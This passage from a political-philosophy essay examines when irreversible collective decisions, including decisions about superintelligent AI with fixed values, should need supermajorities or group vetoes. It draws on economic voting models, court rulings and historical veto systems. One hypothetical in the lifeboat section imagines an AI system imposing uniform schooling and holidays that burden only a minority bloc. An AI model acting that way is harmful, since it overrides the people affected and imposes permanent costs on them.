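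Suppose k is the share of voters who must agree, and a voter expects to lose E × (1 − k) from decisions that go against her and 1/(1 − k) from bargaining. Her total expected loss is lowest when 1 − k equals 1 divided by the square root of E. If E is 4, she wants the rule to require half the voters to agree, and if E is 100, nine-tenths. This invented formula shows why Buchanan and Tullock wanted different rules for different subjects. They would require near-unanimity for changes to established human or property rights, where a person could lose a great deal, but not for most ordinary government activities, such as schooling and fire safety.

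They expected people to agree more easily on rules than on policies. In Essential Scholars' (2023) summary of Buchanan's reasoning, people would agree unanimously on constitutional rules that let them make policy without unanimity. But the cost calculation assumes that nobody knows who will belong to the deciding group. Once the blocs are fixed, the 40 lose just as much under a rule requiring 60 votes as under one requiring 51, and the 60 lose nothing under either. The 40 are protected only if the rule requires at least 61 votes, which would stop the 60 from deciding alone. People who know which bloc they belong to will therefore disagree about the voting rule as well.

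### The lifeboat

Waldron defends majority rule but accepts a limit on it, which he credits to a conversation with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. If someone has to go overboard from an overcrowded lifeboat, the passengers should not choose that person by majority vote, but they may vote on a general rule for choosing, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave.

This limit is easy to evade if a rule only has to be general in its wording, so it also matters whether voters can predict who will bear the burden. Everyone in the boat can probably see who is oldest, so a vote for the second rule is close to a vote against one passenger. Drawing straws is different because nobody knows who will lose. An AI system might raise the same problem as the second rule by requiring all 100 people to attend the same schools and keep the same holidays, when everyone knows that only the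 40 would have to change how they live.

### What courts have required

The German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces plutonium. Officials had granted the first construction permit in 1972 under the Atomic Energy Act, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A lower court thought parliament should have set more specific criteria for such reactors, given the dangers of plutonium.

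The Constitutional Court held that only the legislature could decide whether to permit the peaceful use of nuclear energy, because the decision would have far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. It upheld the Act because parliament had made that basic decision by passing it. Officials could judge the remaining risks, but the worse an accident's consequences would be, the less likely it had to be. The Court added that parliament might have to reconsider its decision if unexpected dangers emerged. Reconsidering would be little help if parliament could no longer change course.

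In the United States, the major questions doctrine limits what presidents and agencies can do under vague laws. If they claim a power of vast economic and political significance, they must show that Congress clearly authorized it, especially if nobody has used the law that way before. The Supreme Court formally adopted the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022.

The future of the major questions doctrine is uncertain. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled that a 1977 emergency law did not let the president impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency laws, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff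 Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

If the doctrine survives, a president would find it harder to use an old emergency law to give AI systems police powers, but Congress could still grant those powers through an ordinary law. Like the Kalkar ruling, the doctrine determines which institution must decide but doesn't require a larger majority. The 40 would gain an open debate in the legislature, but the 60 would still win if the legislature mirrored the voters.

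### A test for decisions about AI

These theories and rulings, together with Andrae's work on reversibility, suggest four questions to ask about a decision:

- Could later voters undo it at a cost they would be willing to pay?
- How many people would it affect, and how much of their lives?
- Would it change who can make decisions later?
- Would it settle fundamental values, such as which rights people have?

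A reasonable rule would require more than an ordinary vote when a decision is hard to undo, has wide effects, and either changes who can decide later or settles fundamental values. One of these features alone should not be enough. An ordinary vote should suffice for a tax law, which affects everyone but which the next parliament can repeal, and for demolishing a town hall, which is permanent but which few people's lives depend on. This rule would not help the 40 on the first nine issues, because it addresses permanence and not the fact that they always lose.

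The rule also has a drawback. It would have made it easier for men to block giving women the vote, because that change was hard to undo, affected everyone and changed who could decide later. Limiting the third question to decisions that take away people's say would not remove the problem, because giving some voters a say can leave others permanently outvoted, as the earlier example of 150 digital minds shows.

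The test gives different answers for three decisions about AI:

| | Licensing law for frontier models | Delegating lethal force to AI | Fixing a superintelligence's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can later voters undo it? | Yes, by repealing it | At first, then less and less | No |
| How wide are its effects? | Developers and their users | From one battlefield to a whole country | Nearly everyone |
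| Does it change who can decide later? | Very little | Yes, if AI replaces most soldiers and police | Yes |
| Does it settle fundamental values? | Mostly not | Yes | Yes |
| Does it need more than an ordinary vote? | No | Sometimes | Yes |

#### Licensing frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would create a regulator for them and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Congress would pass any of these as ordinary law, and a later Congress could repeal it in the same way.

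Requiring more than a majority could make an irreversible outcome more likely. If a licensing bill won a majority but not the required supermajority, developers would face fewer limits on releasing a model that nobody could recall.

A license could still be permanent even though the licensing law is not. If a regulator approved a superintelligent system that nobody could switch off, the regulator would have made a far larger decision than Congress did when it passed the law. By the German Constitutional Court's reasoning, the legislature should make that decision itself, and by the test above, the decision should need more than an ordinary vote.

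#### Delegating lethal force

Congress already uses ordinary laws to regulate military AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 included provisions on how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so it has regular chances to revise these provisions.

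How much lethal force a law delegates to AI matters more than whether it delegates any. Congress could let a ship's defenses fire automatically at incoming missiles and withdraw the permission a year later. But a law that replaced most soldiers and police with AI systems should need more than an ordinary vote, because the government might not allow a later Congress to repeal it.

Waldron's lifeboat example also suggests that a majority may choose general rules for when an AI system can use force, but should not choose whom the system kills. The majority should not get around this limit by writing a rule whose conditions only members of one group could meet.

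#### Fixing a superintelligence's values

The tenth decision raises every concern in the test, but it combines two questions that the 100 voters could decide separately: which values the system will enforce, and whether anyone can change them later. If they kept the values open to revision, choosing the first version would be much closer to ordinary politics, and only a proposal to make the values permanent would need a special vote. This works only if people really can revise the system, and voters may have to trust the engineers who built it on that point.

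An earlier decision is whether to build such a system. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all, and warn that the public may miss its chance to shape what happens. If building a superintelligence would itself be irreversible, the special procedure should apply to the decision to build it.

### Who classifies the decision?

Somebody has to apply any such test. If a simple majority decides whether an issue is special, the 60 can vote that the tenth decision is ordinary and then win it, 60 to 40 both times. If an issue becomes special whenever 40 voters say so, the 40 can declare the route of the road a fundamental question and block it. The voters could hold another vote on who should classify issues, but they would need a rule for that vote too, and so on without end.

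Having a court classify decisions doesn't end this regress because, as Waldron points out, judges also decide by majority. On the US Supreme Court, five votes beat four. He sees no fairness argument for majority rule among judges, because they don't represent anybody. A court might still classify the tenth decision more impartially than the 60 would, as long as the 60 had not appointed the judges.

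In practice, the regress stops when enough people accept a starting rule. The best time to agree on one is before anybody knows who will be in the majority, the situation Buchanan and Tullock imagined. People could list in advance the decisions that need special treatment, such as any law that makes an AI system's values unchangeable. A list leaves less room for self-serving interpretation than a general standard, but its drafters will not foresee every kind of permanent decision.

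Another option is to limit how often a minority can demand special treatment. If the 40 could do so on only one issue in ten, they would have a reason to save their claim for the permanent decision and let the road go ahead. But they would need to recognize that decision when it came, and the 60 could defeat the scheme by proposing two permanent decisions instead of one.

#### Splitting a large decision

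People could also stay below a 10 percent threshold by splitting a decision into small steps, like the twenty in the earlier example that each carried a 5 percent risk of permanence. It would help to apply the threshold to the combined risk of each new step and those before it. If the steps are independent, that risk is 9.75 percent after two steps and about 14 percent after three, so the third step would need the special vote. The blocs would still argue about each estimate and about which steps belong to the same series.

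The Kalkar ruling shows how hard this can be. The lower court feared that industrial use of breeder reactors would lead to dangerous constraints. The Constitutional Court replied that the reactor was only a prototype and that the legislature would decide about large-scale use in the 1990s at the earliest. That was legally true, but an expensive prototype can create jobs, expertise and political support that make large-scale use harder to reject later. An AI company could likewise say that each new model is only one more experiment and that the real decision is still to come.

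#### Acting before anyone votes

A special voting rule has no effect on decisions made without a vote. Stanger gives the example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it publicly. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a single company made such an important decision without public deliberation. The company could reverse this decision by releasing the model later, but it could not have undone publishing the model's weights.

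Governments can also act first. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The National Security Agency chooses the models through a classified process, and Stanger reports that the government will not publish the implementing rules. An agency is therefore already classifying AI systems by importance, using criteria the public cannot see or dispute.

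Courts may respond too late. The government had collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs by the time the Supreme Court struck them down, according to The Regulatory Review. The government can refund that money, but building a superintelligence may be irreversible.

The special procedure should therefore apply to anyone who wants to take a permanent step, including companies and presidents. An ordinary majority could forbid such steps in advance, and lifting the ban for a particular system would then require more than an ordinary vote. This puts the burden on the people who want to take the step. It also favors waiting, which can do permanent harm too, as supporters of the West German missiles argued.

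## How large a majority should an irreversible decision need?

If the 100 voters agree that a permanent decision needs a larger majority than an ordinary decision does, they still have to choose how large. Economists have calculated the best threshold under various assumptions, and their answers range from a bare majority to the conclusion that no majority would be large enough.

### The case for one half

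In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, Rae (1969) asked which rule a person should want before she knows what the group will vote on. The group can disappoint her by rejecting a proposal she favors or by imposing one she opposes. Rae assumed that people vote independently, that each is equally likely to vote yes or no, and that every disappointment matters equally. On these assumptions, she is disappointed least often under simple majority rule. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved that no other threshold does as well.

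In a committee of five, there are 32 equally likely patterns of votes. The table counts the patterns that disappoint any one member.

| Votes needed | Rejects what she favors | Imposes what she opposes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 of 5 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 of 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from three votes to four prevents four unwanted changes but blocks six wanted ones. That is worse overall if the two errors are equally bad. Rae noted that a conservative might mind unwanted change more than unwanted stability, and anyone might if the change is permanent, since a later vote can end a delay. If an unwanted change is more than 1.5 times as bad as a blocked one, requiring four votes is better than requiring three. If it is more than four times as bad, the committee should require all five.

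The result also depends on people voting independently. Suppose three of the five agree to settle each issue among themselves by majority and then vote together. Rae calculated that each of the three would get her way in 12 cases out of 16, up from 11. The other two would get their way in only 8, by chance. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, found that majority rule is best in many settings, but that another rule can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated.

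### The cost of reaching agreement

Rae counted only disappointments, but Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* also counts the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement. Their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if agreement took no time or effort. So in their account, the only reason to let a group overrule anyone is that getting everyone's consent takes too much time and bargaining. As an example of when the effort is worthwhile, they give a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbors before it changes how an owner may use a piece of land.

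This reasoning need not lead to a single number. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) argues that several thresholds can be optimal at once, so that the choice among them needs some other justification. This could happen with the two blocs. The 40 can block a decision only if it requires at least 61 votes, but bargaining gets harder with every extra vote required. The best threshold for one of the 40 is therefore either 51 or 61, and the two are equally good for her if the extra bargaining is exactly as bad as the defeats it prevents.

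Unanimity also protects people only from what the group does. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that someone might rationally put up with harm from private activity because she feared collective action more. That choice makes less sense if a private company could do permanent harm while the group was still looking for agreement.

### What waiting is worth

None of these calculations includes time. When a decision is permanent, people gain something by keeping the choice open until they know more. Economists call this gain option value. Someone who is unsure about selling her family's house can still sell it next year, but if she sells it now, she probably can't get it back.

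Moldovanu and Rosar worked out how option value changes the best threshold. In their model, voters decide in each period whether to stay or leave. Staying gives everyone a payoff of 1/2. Leaving is permanent, and gives 1 to the people who gain from it and 0 to everyone else. The share of people who gain, p, changes at random from one period to the next, and so does who those people are. The average payoff from leaving is p, so if the group could come back, it should leave whenever p is above 1/2.

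Because it can't come back, staying has an extra value, V, and the group should leave only if p is at least 1/2 + V. The option value is

V = d × the expected value of max(0, V + 1/2 − p),

where d is again the value of a benefit one period later, as a fraction of the same benefit now. To see where this comes from, imagine the next period. If p turns out to be below the threshold, a group that stayed is better off than a group that left, by the amount by which p falls short. If p is above the threshold, the group leaves anyway, so waiting has gained it nothing. V is the average of these gains, discounted by d.

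If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and the threshold is T, the average shortfall is T²/2. Then T − 1/2 = dT²/2, so T = (1 − √(1 − d))/d.

| Value of the next period (d) | Best threshold | Are 60 votes of 100 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 55% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 59% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 67% | No |
| 0.9 | 76% | No |
| 0.99 | 91% | No |

At d = 0.9, for example, leaving with 60 percent support gains the average voter 0.1 in the current period but gives up an option worth 0.26.

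The best threshold also depends on the length of a period. If people discount the future by 5 percent a year and p changes every year, the best threshold is 82 percent. If p changes only once a decade, it falls to 61 percent, because people would have to wait ten years for another chance.

Even thresholds this high can fail over repeated votes, because the permanent option needs to win only once. With a threshold of 76 percent and a new p drawn each period, leaving has a 24 percent chance of winning any one vote and a 94 percent chance of winning at least one in ten. Real opinion rarely swings this much, but the side that wants to leave still has an advantage if it can keep calling votes, since the other side has to win every one.

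#### When no majority is large enough

If leaving benefits fewer than half of the people on average, and the future matters enough, the group should never leave. The exact condition is that d, the weight on the future, is at least 1/(2(1 − average p)), where p is the share of people who benefit from leaving. If p averages 0.4, d must be at least 0.83.

Suppose d is 0.9 and everybody happens to gain from leaving today. Leaving gives each person an extra 1/2 now, but in every later period it gives the average person 0.4 instead of 0.5. These losses add up to 0.1 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is more than the 1/2 gained today, so even a unanimous vote to leave would be a mistake.

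Voters in the model understand this and can still make the mistake. If a voter expects the group to leave soon whatever she does, staying today only delays it, so she may as well vote to leave while she gains from it. If everyone reasons like this, the group leaves quickly, even though all of them would have preferred to stay forever. A high enough threshold prevents this, because voters can no longer expect the group to leave soon.

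In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, p averages about 43 percent. At d = 0.9, their formulas imply that a rush is possible under simple majority rule but not if the threshold is above about 79 percent. The average voter loses about 0.4 from the rush, where 1 is what a person who gains from leaving gets in one period. At d = 0.99, she loses about 6.8, and the loss grows without limit as d approaches 1.

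Setting the threshold too high does less damage than setting it too low. When leaving is usually beneficial, the loss from too high a threshold approaches a limit below 1 as d approaches 1. If the wait becomes too long, even people who currently lose from leaving start to vote for it, which shortens the delay.

This asymmetry is a good reason to choose a high threshold when a permanent decision could turn out very badly, but not to require unanimity for everything. If every value of p is equally likely and d is 0.9, thresholds of 50 and 90 percent do about equally well, and both do much better than unanimity, because an option that people can never use has no value.

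#### Letting either side win for good

Moldovanu and Rosar also consider a rule under which either side needs a supermajority to win. If, say, two-thirds vote to leave, the group leaves, and if two-thirds vote to stay, it stays forever. Otherwise it votes again. Nigel Farage described something similar before the Brexit referendum, when he said that a two-thirds to one-third win for staying would end the matter.

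This rule prevents the rush whatever the margin, as long as the future matters enough. Voters who fear that the group will leave at a bad moment can end that danger by making staying permanent. That makes staying more valuable, so even people who would gain from leaving today prefer to stay. The exact threshold then matters less.

Separatists in Alberta would have had to win two votes to leave Canada. On October 19, 2026, Albertans chose between remaining in Canada and holding a binding referendum on separation later. Turnout on the question was 70.4 percent, according to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026). About 75 percent voted to remain, and Premier Danielle Smith promised not to call another vote on separation while she is in office, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026), but her promise does not bind her successors.

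The rule's weak point is that it works only if a group can commit itself to sticking to its decision. The 100 voters could vote by a large margin never to build an AI system with unchangeable values, but later voters would have to keep enforcing that decision.

### Thresholds in real referendums

The Brexit, Quebec and Scottish referendums required only a simple majority, but Montenegro required 55 percent when it voted on leaving its union with Serbia in 2006. There, 55.5 percent voted to leave, about 2,100 votes more than necessary.

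Leaving the European Union won with 51.9 percent of the vote, so it would have failed under Montenegro's 55 percent rule. On the extreme assumption that support (p) could be anything between 0 and 1, 51.9 percent would have been enough only for people who valued the next period at 14 percent of the current one or less (d ≤ 0.14). If p moved only between 45 and 55 percent, the best threshold at d = 0.9 would be 52.6 percent, slightly more than the vote for leaving. At d = 0.99 it would be about 54 percent, and Montenegro's rule would have been strict enough.

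The right threshold therefore depends heavily on how much voters might still learn or change. For a familiar question on which opinion has barely moved in years, 55 percent may be enough. The higher thresholds in the table seem more appropriate for adopting an AI system that enforces one set of values on everyone, because nobody has lived under one and the share of people who would gain from it could be almost anything.

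A narrow vote to stay can leave the question of independence open, as it did in Quebec. In 1995, 49.4 percent of voters there chose independence. Thirty-one years later, the pro-independence Parti Québécois pledged to hold another referendum in its first term and won enough seats to form a minority government. Its leader then gave the referendum lower priority, according to Global News' *PQ leader says referendum not immediate priority* (2026). A post-election poll in Global News' *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority* (2026) suggests that the party could have won a majority without the pledge.

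### How a threshold changes the way people vote

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) shows that a higher threshold can make individual voters less cautious, even though it might be expected to make the group more cautious.

The model has two periods. A project costs each person c per period, and in each period a person has some chance, here one half, of getting a benefit of 1. If the group adopts the project in the first period, it runs for both periods. Otherwise, people find out whether they would benefit in the second period and vote again. The group has to choose one voting threshold in advance for all projects, without knowing c.

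If c is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best threshold lies between 7/11 (about 64 percent) and two-thirds. Simple majority rule, which would be best if the first vote were final, becomes the worst rule, behind even unanimity.

In a large group voting on a low-cost project (c = 0.2), a person who gets no benefit in the first period expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 from adopting it now. Under simple majority rule, the project has about an even chance of passing next time, so waiting is worth half of 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.15, and she votes no. Under a two-thirds rule, the project has almost no chance of passing later, so waiting is worth about zero and she votes yes. The project then passes unanimously in the first period.

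Suppose an expensive project has c = 0.8. Someone who benefits today expects 1 + 0.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 from adopting it. Under simple majority rule she votes for it anyway, because waiting is worth −0.15, since the project might pass next time, when she might not benefit. Under a two-thirds rule she no longer fears that, so she votes no.

In both cases the higher threshold improves the outcome, since the average person gains from the cheap project and loses from the expensive one. But the first case also shows the risk that people who expect deadlock later will accept a permanent decision now, before they know how it will affect them.

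Messner and Polborn also found that the chance to vote again can hurt a group. An individual is never worse off for being able to wait, since she can ignore the option. But a group of more than five people does better on average with one final vote by simple majority than with two votes that share the same threshold, even the best one. With two votes, a bad project that fails the first time can still pass the second, and people vote differently in the first round because they worry about the second. The harm disappears if the group can set a low threshold for the first vote and a high one for the second, but then someone has to judge whether a proposal is new or an old one under another name.

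Their best threshold is well below the 76 and 91 percent that Moldovanu and Rosar's model gives when the future matters a great deal, partly because their own model has only two periods, which count equally. For a decision that might last for generations, Moldovanu and Rosar's model seems the better guide.

#### Impatient voters

Groups also have to decide when to stop gathering evidence. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group that learns about two options over time and votes as soon as enough members have made up their minds. Under majority rule, a single extremely impatient member can make everyone rush. Suppose she would accept either option just to be finished. Someone who leans toward the first option would like more evidence, but worries that if the evidence shifts slightly, the impatient member will help the other side win. So he votes for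 the first option at once, and his opponents vote early for the same reason.

A supermajority rule prevents this, because one impatient member can no longer supply the deciding vote. One extremely patient member can't delay everyone else either, unless the rule requires unanimity. This favors a threshold of something like two-thirds or three-quarters over a simple majority or unanimity. The argument seems relevant to AI, where some people would lose a great deal of money by waiting.

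#### An experiment

These results all assume that voters calculate well. *Collective Experimentation* (Freer, Martinelli and Wang, 2019) tested a related model with 96 students in groups of three. Each group could try a risky policy, learn who would gain from it, and then adopt or drop it. In theory, the groups should have done best without a vote in the middle, because voters would abandon good policies too early.

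In practice, groups that voted by simple majority at every stage did better. The students were too optimistic about the policy. Adopting it was a mistake when only one of the three had turned out to be a winner. In those cases, groups without the middle vote adopted it 36 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for groups with that vote. The middle vote also stopped some good policies, but it helped on balance. The experiment didn't test supermajorities or truly irreversible choices, but it suggests that an additional chance to stop can help more than a theoretically perfect rule.

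### What the models assume away

#### Strength of feeling

In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, each winner gains as much from leaving as each loser loses. If each loser lost twice as much as each winner gained, leaving would need two-thirds support to break even, before counting any option value. In the example, if the 60 gain 1 each from the AI system's values and the 40 lose 2 each, the total is 60 − 80 = −20. If the 40 lose only 1 each, the total is +20. The vote is 60 to 40 both times, so no fixed threshold can separate the two cases.

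#### A costly status quo

In the models, waiting is also fairly harmless. Suppose staying gives people 0.4 per period instead of 0.5, because their present situation is bad. With p equally likely to take any value and d = 0.9, the best threshold falls from 76 to 52 percent. If staying gives them only 0.3, the threshold falls to 36 percent, so even a minority should be able to decide to leave.

According to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, Rousseau wanted more than a bare majority for important decisions unless they were urgent. In a passage that Rae quotes, he wrote that a majority of one should be enough when a group has to decide instantly. A decision about advanced AI could be both very important and very urgent, in which case Rousseau's two principles would conflict.

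A deadline makes the conflict sharper. Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova (2026), in *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules*, calculate when to stop a vote if ballots arrive gradually and each day of delay does some harm. The lead one side needs falls to zero at the deadline, because no more ballots will arrive. They tested a version of their rule on referendums held by Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on how to run it. With an error tolerance of 2 percent, the rule would have decided the median referendum on day 11 of 28 and reached a different result from the final vote in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

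Finding out quickly what the majority wants is a different problem from protecting people against a permanent mistake. If the required majority shrinks as a deadline approaches, whoever sets the deadline has power over the result. An AI company could create such a deadline by announcing that a rival is about to finish first.

#### A bloc that always loses

The assumption that matters most to the 40 is that people's interests change. In both models, waiting is valuable because a voter who loses today may gain later. Moldovanu and Rosar note that simple majority rule would be best if everyone's interests stayed the same. Messner and Polborn reach the same conclusion and say their model is a poor fit for questions such as ethnic or gender quotas in hiring, where people already know whether they would benefit.

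So option value can't justify giving the 40 a larger say if neither bloc will ever change its mind. Keeping the option open protects people who might change their minds, including members of the 60 who would later regret the decision. Requiring a supermajority for the sake of a persistent minority needs a different argument, such as public equality or keeping the peace, and neither determines how large the supermajority should be.

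What a threshold does for a fixed bloc is a matter of counting:

| Votes needed out of 100 | Smallest bloc that can stop the decision |
|---|---|
| 51 | 50 |
| 55 | 46 |
| 67 | 34 |
| 76 | 25 |
| 91 | 10 |

If 100 voters are split into blocs of 60 and 40, a two-thirds rule protects the 40 as long as they stay together, because the 60 need seven more votes. But the 60 could meet the demands of seven people and ignore the other 33. If the blocs were 70 and 30, the 70 could make the permanent decision alone, even though each of the 30 might lose just as much as each of the 40 would have. Protecting the 30 would take a threshold of 71. Protecting a group of ten would take a threshold of 91, and then any ten people could stop a decision that the other ninety needed.

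## What happens when a minority can block a decision?

A high threshold lets any large enough minority block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, any 34 of the 100 voters can stop the tenth decision, whichever bloc they belong to. A group veto gives that power to a particular group. If the rules require the consent of most of the 40, then 21 of them can block a proposal that the other 79 voters want.

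Now suppose each bloc has a veto, so that a proposal needs at least 31 votes from the bloc of 60 and 21 from the bloc of 40. It could pass with only 52 votes, but it would fail with 80 if the bloc of 40 split evenly. Such a veto can protect even a bloc of ten. A threshold of 91 would also protect that bloc, but it would let any other ten people block decisions too. However, somebody has to decide which groups get a veto, and people outside those groups don't get this protection.

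In *Gordon v. Lance* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a West Virginia rule that required 60 percent support for public borrowing. The Court admitted, in a passage quoted in *Majoritarianism and Minoritarianism in the Law of Democracy* (2024), that any such rule "gives disproportionate power to the minority". It accepted this one partly because the rule did not disadvantage any identifiable group.

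### The case for group vetoes

John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and former US vice president, gave the classic argument for group vetoes in the 1840s. He thought a numerical majority would always use the government to benefit itself at other people's expense. To prevent this, he wanted a "concurrent majority", in which each major interest in society had to consent. He expected this to produce compromise, because nobody can do without a government for long. He pointed out that juries have to be unanimous and usually manage to agree.

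Calhoun most wanted to protect slavery, which he called "a positive good". Enslaved people made up more than half the population of South Carolina, but they had no vote, and his scheme gave them no veto. A veto for the slave states therefore protected a national minority's power to oppress a majority at home. Anyone who proposes a group veto has to ask who speaks for the group and whom the group rules.

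The modern case for a minority veto comes from Arend Lijphart, a political scientist who studied how divided societies can stay democratic. He recommended a shared government, proportional representation, autonomy for each group, and a veto as the final protection. He did not expect groups to use the veto often, and *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) sets out his three reasons. A group that blocks too much invites others to block its own proposals. Just having the veto makes a group feel secure, so the group has less need to use it. And every group can see that constant vetoes would bring the government to a halt.

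A group may also agree to join only if it has a veto. In the example, the 40 might refuse to take part in a vote on permanent AI values unless they could block the result.

### How groups have used their vetoes

| Veto | Who could use it | Recorded use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium's alarm bell | Three-quarters of a language group in parliament | Twice by 2017 | Delay |
| Northern Ireland's petition of concern | 30 of 108 members | 115 to 118 times in 2011–16 | Many blocked proposals |
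| Bosnia's vital interest veto | Most of one people's delegates | Nine court rulings in 1996–2013 | Court upheld four |
| Cyprus's veto on tax laws | Most Turkish Cypriot representatives | Blocked new tax laws in 1961 | Crisis, then collapse |
| Poland's liberum veto | Any one deputy | About a third of some 150 sessions passed no laws | Paralysis |

Belgium's alarm bell procedure is the mildest of these. If three-quarters of the French-speaking or Dutch-speaking members declare that a bill would gravely damage relations between the communities, parliament suspends it and sends it to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of ministers from both groups and has to propose a way forward. The bill can still pass afterwards.

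#### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's petition of concern can stop a proposal altogether. The 1998 peace agreement set up an Assembly shared between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Any 30 members can sign a petition against a proposal. As Schwartz (2014) explains in *Petitions of Concern*, the proposal then needs either a majority of the whole Assembly, of unionists and of nationalists, or 60 percent overall with at least 40 percent of each side.

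Members filed only seven petitions of concern before the Assembly's suspension in 2002, then 33 in 2007–11. McCulloch counts 118 in 2011–16, while The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* reports 115. The totals exaggerate the change, because members could file a separate petition against each amendment to a bill. The 118 petitions concerned only 33 topics.

The increase was partly because the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had won more than 30 seats, so it no longer needed another party's signatures. Its members signed 86 of the petitions The Detail counted, 82 of them without any other party. In November 2015, the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked it. Petitions also shielded three of the five members whom the Assembly's standards commissioner had found guilty of misconduct since 2012.

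McCulloch still judges the record fairly kindly. By her classification, about 70 percent of the topics in 2011–16 concerned matters such as language, culture or education, which other countries' vetoes also cover. Another 12 percent were questions of equality without a specifically unionist or nationalist side, and 18 percent were doubtful, including the protection of members from investigation. The Assembly also kept passing laws. Schwartz found that it had passed 86 since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto. But this count leaves out proposals that people held back because they expected a veto.

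The British Parliament could also break a deadlock in the Assembly. It passed welfare reform for Northern Ireland after the Assembly's parties had blocked each other, and later legalized same-sex marriage there. If a group vetoed a worldwide decision about AI, no higher parliament could step in.

In 2022, a British law began to require that the petition have signatures from more than one party. Groups still use it for the kind of dispute it was meant for. According to Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026), the DUP tabled one in November 2026 against a bill on education in the Irish language. Unionists once dominated Northern Ireland's politics, but according to the title of an *Irish Times* column by Emerson (2026), *Unionists have begun to think of themselves as a minority*. That is a reason for a majority to accept mutual vetoes, since it may become a minority and need one.

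#### Bosnia, Cyprus and Poland

Bosnia's constitution lets a majority of the Bosniak, Croat or Serb delegates in one chamber declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. If another group disputes this, a three-person commission has five days to find a compromise. If it fails, the Constitutional Court decides. By 2013 the Court had decided nine cases, upholding three Bosniak vetoes and one Croat veto. Schwartz suggests that groups rarely use this veto partly because they have to defend it in court. They can also block laws more easily through a separate veto for Bosnia's two territorial units. Jews, Roma and people who reject ethnic labels have no vital-interest veto.

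Cyprus's 1960 constitution limited vetoes to a list of subjects. Tax laws needed separate majorities of the Greek and Turkish Cypriot representatives. In 1961, the Turkish Cypriots blocked new tax laws because they thought the government was too slow to fill their quota of public jobs. The president, Archbishop Makarios, kept collecting taxes under the old laws and said that nobody could use the tax veto to bargain over something else. The shared government collapsed amid violence at the end of 1963, though the veto was not the only cause of the conflict. The case shows that a group can use a narrow veto to press much wider demands.

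Poland's liberum veto was the most extreme case, because any single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Deputies first used it this way in 1652, and neighboring powers later found that bribing one deputy was enough to keep Poland weak. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. Calhoun still admired the Polish system because it had lasted two centuries. Poland abolished the veto in its constitution of 1791, after Russia, Prussia and Austria had begun to divide up the country. The parliament that wrote that constitution had first declared itself a "confederation", a form of assembly that could decide by majority.

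Five cases can't prove much, especially since countries adopt vetoes when their groups already distrust each other. But the differences between the cases fit the explanation that groups show more restraint when a veto is harder to use. Lijphart's prediction of restraint did well where a group needed many signatures or had to justify itself to a court, and badly where one party or one person could easily block a decision. If the 40 get a veto, it therefore matters whether one of them can use it alone or at least 21 must agree.

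### What happens if nobody decides

When a minority vetoes a decision, the group gets whatever outcome follows from not acting. In 1975, Rae objected to Buchanan and Tullock's case for unanimity by arguing that when people disagree, somebody always has an outcome imposed on them. If a neighbor wants a factory to stop polluting and the owner refuses, doing nothing imposes the smoke on the neighbor. A veto therefore gives an advantage to whoever prefers the outcome of inaction.

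The political scientist Anthony McGann built on this in 2004 to argue that majority rule protects minorities better than a supermajority rule does. If the 100 voters form blocs of 38, 37 and 25, any two blocs can win together under majority rule, so the bloc of 25 is as useful an ally as either of the others. Under a two-thirds rule, which is meant to protect minorities, the two larger blocs are the only pair with enough votes to win. The smallest bloc is also too small to block a decision by itself, so nobody has a reason to offer it a deal.

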